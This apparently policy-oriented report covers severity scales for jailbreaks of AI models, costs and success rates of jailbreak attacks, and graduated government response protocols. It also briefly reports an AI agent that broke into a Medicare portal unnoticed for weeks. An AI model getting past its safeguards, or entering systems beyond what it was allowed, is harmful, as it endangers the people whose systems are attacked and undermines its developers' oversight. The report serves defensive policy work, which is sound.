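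### The four axes of Anthropic's scale

Anthropic drafted its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners. Scorers give a jailbreak points on four axes:

1. Capability gain is the uplift, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed experts up, and that could do severe harm. The score is lower if an expert must sort good results from bad ones.
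2. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

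The sum of the points gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

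Adding the points can be reasonable on a scale like this, even though the danger depends on the axes in combination. If each point doubles the danger, a jailbreak with scores of 4, 1, 1 and 0 is 2⁴ × 2¹ × 2¹ × 2⁰ = 2⁶, or 64, times as dangerous as one that scores 0 on every axis. The exponent, 6, is the sum of the points.

The arithmetic fails when a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. A capability-gain score of zero multiplies the danger by one instead of reducing it to nothing, so a useless jailbreak could reach a high level by being easy to use and widely known. Anthropic therefore has a stop rule that ends scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

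Because of the stop rule, the difference between 0 and 1 on the first axis matters a lot. Suppose one jailbreak gives an extreme capability gain but works on a single flaw and is hard to use (4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5), while another gives a slight gain but is broad, easy to use and public (1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7). The second scores higher, though the first might be what an attacker targeting a power grid needs. If scorers decided that the second jailbreak's slight gain was no gain, it would drop to CJS-0.

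Under another rule, which deals with the first jailbreak, scorers may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of good reasons to raise a level: a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a jailbreak with no quick fix, and a jailbreak that becomes much worse in combination with another open finding. It is unclear whether scorers can also raise a finding that the stop rule has put at CJS-0.

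In the decision rule, capability gain corresponds roughly to 1−s, and the other axes help to estimate h, the harm. The scale leaves out e and c, so readers cannot tell from a level whether a restriction would work or what it would cost. It also doesn't account for where the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot.

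### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show that a finding's level depends on when someone assigns it. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because attackers would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems before anyone could repair them. The same output today would provide no capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

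The CVSS base score is still 10. Both numbers are correct, because CVSS measures what the flaw does to a vulnerable machine, while CJS measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options. But a CJS level goes out of date, so anyone who quotes one should give its date and list the tools the scorers compared against. Someone also has to rescore old findings, or a restriction could be based on a CJS-3 that has since become a CJS-0.

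### Two scores for the Amazon finding

The jailbreak behind the June order is a good test of the scale because the two sides described it so differently. The scores below are the author's own.

| Axis | On Anthropic's evidence | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker public models produced the same results | 4, because no other model posed the same risk |
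| Breadth | Not scored | Low, because it revealed several flaws but through similar tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Medium, because it took a series of prompts and produced one demonstration of an attack |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low, because Amazon found it within two days but reported it privately |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 or CJS-3 |

The gap comes entirely from the scores for capability gain. Anthropic's evidence would lead to CJS-0 even with the highest possible scores on the other three axes, and the officials' account would still total 4 with the lowest. Arguing in June about how clever the prompts were would therefore not have settled the disagreement.

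The scale doesn't show which column is right, since the technique might also have worked on harder tasks. Even on Amazon's tasks, a score of zero is right only if the other models did the work about as quickly and reliably as Fable 5. If Fable 5 needed one attempt where a small model needed fifty, an attacker would gain something, and a score of 1 might be fairer.

Officials could also have used judgement to raise the level in the right-hand column, since Anthropic had no fix ready on June 12. But they would have had to give a reason that others could examine, which they did not have to do for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter.

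### The price of breaking a safeguard

The evidence on uplift in June came mostly from Anthropic, which had a stake in the answer. For the last two axes, scorers can now use an outside measurement. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four models under identical conditions and published the results on July 29 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its software combined parts of known jailbreaks into a wide range of attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts. The researchers then estimated how much an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

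The researchers spent $58 to find a jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field they tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the cost for Grok.

A scorer could turn these prices into points. A jailbreak that costs $24 to find is almost as easy to discover as a public one, especially since some of the building blocks came from public forums and anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes. But the price doesn't measure capability gain, because a cheap jailbreak of a weak model may be useless to an attacker.

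The figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks too, so a skilled attacker might break Fable 5 for less than $14,000. The test also can't settle the dispute over Amazon's report, because it took place after Anthropic had added its new classifier, and it covered universal jailbreaks, whereas Anthropic described Amazon's as narrow.

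The large differences between models create another problem for the scale. If "tools that attackers already have" includes Grok 4.5 after a $24 jailbreak, a jailbreak of any other model scores zero for everything the jailbroken Grok can do. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other's model to justify calling their own jailbreaks informational. Scorers can avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other models do while their safeguards work, or by scoring a technique once for all the models it affects.

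0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival score from 0 to 10, takes the second approach. The share of developers affected counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, and the technique's flexibility and the danger of its outputs for 30% each. A jailbreak that gets half marks for both flexibility and danger scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 3.65 if it affects one developer in five and one model in ten, and 7 if it affects all of them. On Anthropic's scale, the level could instead fall as more models gave attackers the same help. 0DIN's score is therefore better for estimating how many developers have a repair to make, while officials who want to know what restricting one model would achieve will learn more from Anthropic's.

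### When the baseline rises

A finding's severity level falls when the tools available for comparison improve, which can happen for two reasons. With Log4Shell, defenders caught up, so the lower level reflects a real fall in danger. But the level also falls when attackers get better tools, even though the danger may be growing.

This happened in September 2026 with GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model whose ability to build exploits later featured in the House report. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, also found strong cyber capabilities. Anyone who jailbreaks Fable 5 to write similar exploits now gains little beyond what GLM-5.3 already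 offers. The jailbreak might therefore be rated CJS-0, even though attackers in general are much better equipped than they were in April.

Scores for capability gain can also miss a large increase that happens in small steps. Suppose each new model is 20% more useful to attackers than the best one already available, and scorers consider 20% a minor gain. No jailbreak of these models would get a high score for capability gain, yet after five models attackers would have tools about two and a half times as useful as before (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5).

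A low level is still correct as a measure of how much restricting one model would achieve. But officials may wrongly take CJS-0 to mean that nothing needs doing, when banks and hospitals urgently need to strengthen their defences.

Scorers could reduce that danger by giving each finding a second level, measured against a fixed date such as January 2026. The first level would inform decisions about the model, and the second would inform decisions about defences. Scorers would need to update the fixed date occasionally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice. If the date never changed, scorers would still rate that capability as alarming.

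### Who does the scoring

A developer has a reason to rate jailbreaks of its own models low. The floor rule gives some protection, because the developer can't use judgement to reduce a level after adding up the points. But if the developer also scores capability gain, it can enter a zero, which ends the process before any points count.

Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors running their own scoring system. It favors moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets widely used software security guidance. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in promoting it, but the developers do have a conflict of interest.

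In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easily attackers can deploy them (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). With a shared system, officials wouldn't have to translate between each developer's scale, but the conflict of interest would remain because the forum's members include the companies whose models the system would cover.

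The government could write the scale instead. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would check the safeguards at each level. These levels would apply to whole models rather than single jailbreaks, but the same agencies could rate both. Officials would have to publish the rubric for it to serve as a common language, because outsiders who disagree with a rating cannot otherwise find the input they dispute. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities but chose not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*.

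Honest scorers will also disagree, as outside reviewers often did with Claude Mythos Preview's ratings of software flaws. Jailbreaks are probably harder to grade, since phrases like "significantly accelerates domain experts" leave a lot of room for interpretation. A one-level disagreement matters a great deal when each level is several times more serious than the last.

The floor rule could make this worse, depending on who can raise a level. If three agencies can each raise it, and each independently has a 20% chance of overrating a given jailbreak, the chance that at least one overrates it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The most alarmed agency would decide almost every close case. It would be better to have two teams score a finding separately, publish the points for each axis, and require a majority to raise the level.

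### Findings outside cybersecurity

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and its arrangements for reporting jailbreaks also differ by type of risk. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* contrasts the company's open channel for cyber jailbreaks with its tightly restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure after the June order rather than to the severity of the risks. That is plausible, but biology also warrants more secrecy because vulnerabilities in the human body can't be fixed with a software update.

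Capability gain would be much harder to score for biological weapons. Testers can check a cyber jailbreak by giving several models the same code and seeing which of the models' attacks work. They can't safely make a pathogen to find out whether a model's instructions were correct, so they would depend on expert opinion or harmless substitutes. A biological scale should also have an axis for countermeasures, which NSABB included in its 2012 criteria for bird flu papers.

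Ease of use is simpler to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the chance for requests for help with chemical weapons was 5.7% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may notice and ban the account, but an attacker who can keep trying may still get past a safeguard that stops 98.6% of attempts.

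The agents' break-ins don't fit the scale. Nobody had jailbroken the models, so scorers would have no technique to rate for discoverability or ease of weaponisation. A scale for such incidents would need other inputs, including what the agent could reach, what it changed, how long the break-in went unnoticed and whether the developer could have stopped it. The Medicare break-in would score low for known harm but high for how long it went unnoticed.

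## Graduated response protocols between developers and governments

A graduated response protocol is an advance agreement on what to do when a finding reaches a given level of severity. For each level, it sets out the response, who decides, the deadlines and the conditions for ending the response. Severity levels have no effect without such an agreement. The Commerce Department and Anthropic had none in June 2026, so officials improvised their response to the Fable 5 jailbreak in about a day.

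A complete protocol has eight parts:

1. Intake gives finders a known place to send a report, with someone on duty to read it.
2. In an independent check, someone other than the finder and the developer repeats the experiment.
3. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a stated response.
4. Ranked measures give officials a choice of steps between a phone call and a shutdown.
5. A named decider has the authority to order each measure.
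6. Deadlines limit how long each step may take and how long an order lasts without renewal.
7. An appeal lets the developer dispute an order before someone who did not issue it.
8. An exit condition ends or loosens the restriction.

A missing part of a protocol can undermine the others. Without an independent check on reports, a rival's allegation can trigger a response. If only officials can meet the condition for lifting a restriction, as with the funding pauses on virus research, that condition offers little protection unless the restriction also expires on a set date.

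### Why a response needs steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their sanctions in an "enforcement pyramid". Persuasion forms the wide base because regulators use it most. The higher levels are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, loss of the licence. A regulator normally starts with persuasion, which works better when the company knows that harsher sanctions will follow if it refuses to cooperate. The regulator moves up the pyramid if the company refuses and comes back down when it complies.

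The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter because a regulator can seldom justify closing a business. Companies know this, so they can easily ignore a regulator that has no other sanction. In June, officials had few options between persuasion and an export order. When Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, officials issued the order, which took two models offline worldwide.

The enforcement pyramid is based on a company's behaviour, which doesn't show how dangerous its model is. A developer may cooperate fully and still have a very dangerous model, or refuse to fix a jailbreak that really is trivial. A protocol should therefore use a severity scale to set the starting level and then adjust for behaviour, for example by moving up a level when a developer misses a repair deadline. In an emergency, such as when attackers are already using a model against hospitals, starting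 at the bottom with a warning letter would waste time.

The World Health Organization has used an alarm with too few levels. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, its director-general could declare a "public health emergency of international concern" or declare nothing. The WHO made the same declaration for polio in 2014 and Covid-19 in 2020. Its advisers met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and disagreed about whether the new coronavirus justified a declaration. They advised against declaring an emergency yet and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. The WHO declared the emergency a week later. Many governments treated the director-general's March 11 description of the outbreak as a pandemic as the real alarm, although the word had no legal effect under the regulations.

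In 2024 the member countries added a higher tier, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It applies when a communicable disease has spread widely or probably will, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs a coordinated international response. When the director-general called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the regulations had no such category. But in January the advisers had wanted a tier below the existing alarm, for use when the evidence was thin. Officials dealing with a new AI finding usually have thin evidence too, so a protocol for AI needs most of its extra tiers near the bottom.

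### The parts that already exist

Many developers have set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy had two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

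OpenAI also measured a model's help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. However, in all these policies the company writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can revise the policy. The thresholds also mostly concern what a model can do, whereas officials in June were worried about a safeguard that had failed after release.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds and comply with it. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code also requires developers that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The unreached tier is useful because once a model has passed the top tier, no threshold remains to trigger a further response.

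These rules also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

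*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own precautions, lets officials verify what companies claim, and is meant to produce evidence for later policy. The law therefore sets deadlines and provides a way to receive reports, but it doesn't include a ranked set of measures for responding to them. California also still has to work out how to triage the reports it receives. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to the same report.

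None of these rules would clearly have helped in the Medicare case. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and investigators found none of these. The EU's five-day category fits the break-in best, but the victim was in Australia. The rules also require developers to report to regulators, but not to warn the owner of the system their model entered.

The June 2 executive order gave federal agencies until August 1 to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", using their classified tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers could ask the government whether a model met the threshold, and could help choose the trusted partners that would receive the model after the government's early access, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised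 AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

The White House did not publish the framework it announced in August, so outsiders cannot tell where the threshold lies or what happens to a model that crosses it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* had urged the government to use the framework to publish its criteria for restricting a model already on sale, including what separates a repairable bug from a national emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The proposal would let the tests themselves stay secret. Publishing the criteria would also partly address policy scholar Kristian Stout's warning, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, that a voluntary review with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later".

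### Proposals for the missing parts

The idea of a standing process predates Fable 5. In 2024, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by Joe O'Brien and co-authors, proposed a central office mainly to receive reports. Later proposals focus on how officials should respond to them.

CNAS wants the US government to monitor jailbreaks, take in reports of them, assess them and calibrate its response. As part of the monitoring, CAISI and the NSA would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. This can change quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its defences had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If any universal jailbreak had been enough to trigger a suspension, GPT-5.5 would have met that condition on the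 first day of testing.

The two agencies would also reproduce each jailbreak and decide when the public can safely learn of it. They would assess it by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the results are, how many people can obtain it and how "deep" it goes. A shallow jailbreak gets a single forbidden answer, while a deep one keeps working through a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic's severity scale has no separate axis for depth, which is a valuable addition because an attacker can leave an agent to do much of the work.

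CNAS is less specific about how to match responses to evidence. It ranks possible measures but sets no time limits, appeal process or conditions for lifting them. In June, CNAS's process would have given officials much better information, but they could still have imposed an order "until further notice".

Rasser's proposal would supply most of what is missing. Congress would create a review agency, with CAISI as its technical core, and give it a new power to impose emergency measures. Each frontier model would normally go through a 30-day review before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish a written determination within 30 days, supported by independent validation. The government would carry the burden of proof, an order would lapse if the agency missed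 a deadline, and courts could review it.

Rasser's measures have four levels. A narrow jailbreak might need only a fix and monitoring. Moderate uplift would justify narrower access and more detailed records of use. If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would restrict access until the developer fixed the safeguards. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

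Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough for the agency because it would only have to check one specific claim, using results it already had from the review before release. That is plausible for a jailbreak like Amazon's, where testers needed to compare Fable 5 with other models on a known set of tasks. It would work less well for a model the agency had never seen. CAISI is also small, with about 30 staff and roughly $30m in total funding since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84m a year.

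The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that CAISI test models and that the Commerce Department's export office be allowed to restrict one only after a written CAISI finding. For a widely used product, the finding would have to show broad, ongoing harm and reach the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

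A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June controls, which lasted 18 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because officials would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that other models could not. But the requirement of ongoing harm seems too strict, since it would stop officials from acting on a confirmed danger until someone had exploited it. Both proposals also rely on CAISI to be independent, although the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter, can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser proposes fixed terms and protected funding for this reason.

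### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 sets a trigger for dangers nobody has found yet. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

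Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from better prediction. He forecasts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but cannot name them. He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

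The proposal has a numerical trigger, a severe measure and an exit condition that developers can meet through research. However, it doesn't name a government body to make the decisions, and nobody outside a company can measure the perplexity of a model whose weights are secret.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published the company's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also identified three drawbacks, which the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes in detail.

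First, perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives 149 for o3, whose loss is also close to GPT-4o's. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first. OpenAI's own perplexity figures also show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

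Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

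Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2. The model that treats the word as one token has a loss per token of 2, while the model that splits it into two tokens has a loss per token of 1 and appears much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would solve this if the companies used the same text and none had trained on it.

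These objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only trigger, but Pachocki's proposal allows other measurements. Kaplan would add measurements of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A flawed measurement can still be useful for triggering a mild response. For example, crossing a perplexity limit could trigger extra testing by outsiders, and only the results of those tests could stop development.

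### An example with five levels

The table below is an illustration. It borrows from the proposals above but is nobody's official plan.

| Level | Evidence needed | Decider | Measure | Time limit | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Credible report of a bypassed safeguard, or a confirmed break-in | Developer | Tell CAISI and any victim | 24 hours to send it | Recipient confirms receipt |
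| 2. Repair | CAISI reproduces the finding, with little uplift | Developer and CAISI | Fix the flaw and watch for misuse | 30 days | CAISI tests the fix |
| 3. Partial limit | Moderate uplift, or a credible but untested report of large uplift | Director of CAISI | Block or reroute the affected kind of request or activity | 7 days, renewable once | Tests show little uplift, or the fix works |
| 4. Approved users | CAISI confirms large uplift | Commerce secretary, on CAISI's written finding | Restrict the model to vetted users | 14 days, renewable with new evidence | The fix passes a test agreed at the start |
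| 5. Suspension | Attacks under way, or large uplift that milder measures cannot contain | Commerce secretary and a second cabinet member | Switch the model off for everyone | 72 hours, then 7 days at a time | A milder measure can contain the danger |

An order lapses if nobody renews it in time. From level 3 upwards, the developer can appeal to a panel of outside experts with security clearances. The panel must answer within 48 hours, and the order stays in force until it does. A developer that misses a repair deadline moves up one level.

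Level 3 permits action on an untested report because its measures are cheap. In the earlier invented example, a suspension cost $10m a day, and the decision rule required at least a 40% chance that the finding was real. The milder Level 3 measures cost $1m a day and prevent $15m of harm a day if the finding is real, so they are worthwhile once that chance, p, exceeds about 7%.

If officials have already taken the milder measures, a suspension prevents only another p × $10m and costs another $9m, so it is justified only if p exceeds 90%. Officials can therefore act early at level 3 but should normally wait for confirmation before going further. Level 5 makes an exception for attacks already under way.

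### The June 12 finding under the example

Anthropic would have had to tell CAISI about Amazon's report within 24 hours of receiving it. The government's testers would then have learned of the jailbreak from Anthropic, and officials would not have depended on a phone call about something else.

By June 12 the finding would have met the test for level 3, because Amazon was a credible source and officials feared a large uplift that nobody had yet tested. CAISI's director could have ordered Anthropic to send all requests about software to an older model for seven days, while Mythos 5 stayed available to its partners. The suspicion that a China-linked group was using Mythos would have needed a separate report with its own evidence.

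CAISI would have spent those days measuring the uplift. If it found little, the case would have dropped to level 2, and Fable 5 would have been fully available again by June 19, twelve days before customers actually began to regain access. If it found a large uplift, the commerce secretary could have restricted the model to vetted users, with a written finding that would have addressed most of Anthropic's complaints.

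Officials might have gone straight to level 5 anyway. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had received Amazon's warning personally and might well have signed as the second cabinet member. But the order would have lapsed on June 15 unless officials could show that attacks were under way or that milder measures would fail. The larger weakness is legal, because CAISI currently has no authority to restrict a model, so a level 3 order would depend on the developer's prior consent. The Commerce Department could also ignore the table and send another letter under export law, unless Congress or the department had limited that power.

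### The Medicare break-in under the example

The example protocol would have made less difference in Australia, but it would still have helped. OpenAI knew by August 12 that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. The protocol's 24-hour rule would have required a warning by August 13, four weeks before OpenAI sent its email. If the Australian government had then taken the same 14 days to tell the public, people would have known by August 27 instead of September 24.

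OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours. Under the example, the company's level 1 duty would have ended only when somebody at the agency confirmed receiving the warning, so the company would have phoned when it got no reply.

At level 2, the Australian agency would also have had to close the hole in its portal, and OpenAI would have had to contain its agents. If OpenAI could not show quickly that its containment worked, CAISI could have moved the case to level 3 and barred similar agents from working on the open internet without supervision. Levels 4 and 5 would have achieved nothing because no customer could use the agent.

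Nothing in the table would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the break-in, because a protocol starts only when somebody has a finding to report. Outside evaluators working inside the company might have helped. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, so they can verify safety practices and report incidents. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include such evaluators.

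### Weights that nobody can recall

The upper levels of the table depend on the developer controlling access to the model, which it no longer does once it has published the weights. Even a repair at level 2 does little, because an attacker can keep using the old version.

A protocol for open weights therefore has to put its restrictive steps before publication. A developer could give testers a fixed period with the model, perhaps the 30 days in the executive order, and publish the weights at the end unless the testers had confirmed a large uplift. An open-ended hold would let officials block a release by not finishing the tests.

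After publication, the same severity levels should trigger different measures. At level 3, officials might warn the owners of the systems most at risk. At level 4 they could pay for emergency repairs to widely used software, and at level 5 they could tell hospitals and banks to disconnect vulnerable systems. CNAS recommends this kind of defensive work alongside restrictions on the model. Defensive work is the only part of an American protocol that would apply to some of the most dangerous models, such as GLM-5.3. Zhipu has no agreement with the US government and had published the model's weights before American testers found out how capable it was.

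### Evidence that officials cannot publish

Officials may learn from an intercepted message that a foreign group is using a jailbreak. Publishing the message would reveal how officials obtained it, but keeping everything secret would leave the developer unable to respond, as Anthropic complained in June.

One solution is to divide the finding in two. A public part would name the level, the measure and what the developer must do to end the measure. A classified part would contain the evidence, which the appeal panel, the congressional committees and any developer employees with clearances could read. Rasser would require unclassified findings in every case. If officials cannot say publicly what the developer must do, they should at least tell the developer in private.

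METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can work with commercial secrets. The evaluators studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it, and METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

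Readers still have to trust METR, which acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The arrangement does let readers see how much they are taking on trust. A government order that relied mostly on secret evidence could include the same kind of statement. It should probably also have a shorter time limit, because fewer people could catch a mistake in it.

### Several governments at once

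A developer with customers in many countries may have to report one finding to several governments. If an agent disrupted a European power grid and the incident also met the American definitions, the developer would have to file its first reports within two days under the EU code, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Sending every authority the same form on the second day would take the developer little extra work and would inform California almost two weeks before its deadline.

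Governments take longer to coordinate tests than reports. If five governments each reviewed a model for 30 days, one after another, they would delay its release by 150 days. Parallel reviews would take 30 days, but five teams would have to do much the same work. Rasser suggests that allies should first recognise each other's security evaluations, then adopt common test standards, and align their export controls only in the long term. They could start with an existing network of ten governments that work on AI measurement. Rasser's order is sensible because governments can accept the same test result while disagreeing about how much risk to tolerate.

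The measures are harder to share because governments have unequal power over a hosted model. Australia can block a model within its borders, but the United States can take an American model away from everyone, as it did in June. Allied governments had no agreed role in that decision, although banks and hospitals in their countries may have been using Fable 5 to find flaws. A protocol could require the United States to send its finding to allied testers and the developer at the same time, and to let a foreign government keep access for named defenders during a suspension.

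Governments that receive the same warning can still respond differently. In early 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, but many of its members imposed them anyway.

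## Incentives to disclose and to keep an agreement

Travel restrictions can also discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus and promptly reported it. Many governments then banned flights from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Similarly, a graduated response protocol for AI works only if somebody reports the finding, and a developer may keep quiet if it expects a report to get its model switched off.

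### A model of the decision to disclose

A developer that considers only its own interests will disclose a finding when

T > q·R + V

Here T is the value of the trust and help the developer gains, for instance from customers who like its openness or government testers who help with the repair. q is the chance that officials respond with a restriction, and R is the loss the developer would suffer from that restriction. V is what the developer loses to rivals, such as customers who switch.

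Suppose ten developers have each found an equally dangerous jailbreak of their own models. In this invented example, disclosure would earn trust worth $10m to the first developer, $20m to the second and so on up to $100m, but each would lose $5m to rivals. Under a mild policy, disclosure carries a 10% chance of a restriction that costs $100m. A developer therefore discloses if the trust is worth more than 0.1 × $100m + $5m = $15m, and nine of the ten do. Under a harsh policy, disclosure carries a 30% chance of a suspension that costs $200m. This raises the threshold to $65m, and only four disclose.

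The harsh policy can therefore protect the public less, even if it works better whenever officials use it. Suppose it prevents 90% of the harm from each disclosed jailbreak, the mild policy prevents 60%, and neither prevents any harm from jailbreaks that officials never hear about.

| Policy | Developers that disclose | Share of all harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 9 of 10 | 54% |
| Harsh | 4 of 10 | 36% |
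| Harsh, with a penalty for hiding | 9 of 10 | 81% |

In the last row, officials have a 25% chance of discovering a hidden finding and fine the developer $200m if they do. Hiding then has an expected cost of $50m, which brings the threshold for T back down to $15m.

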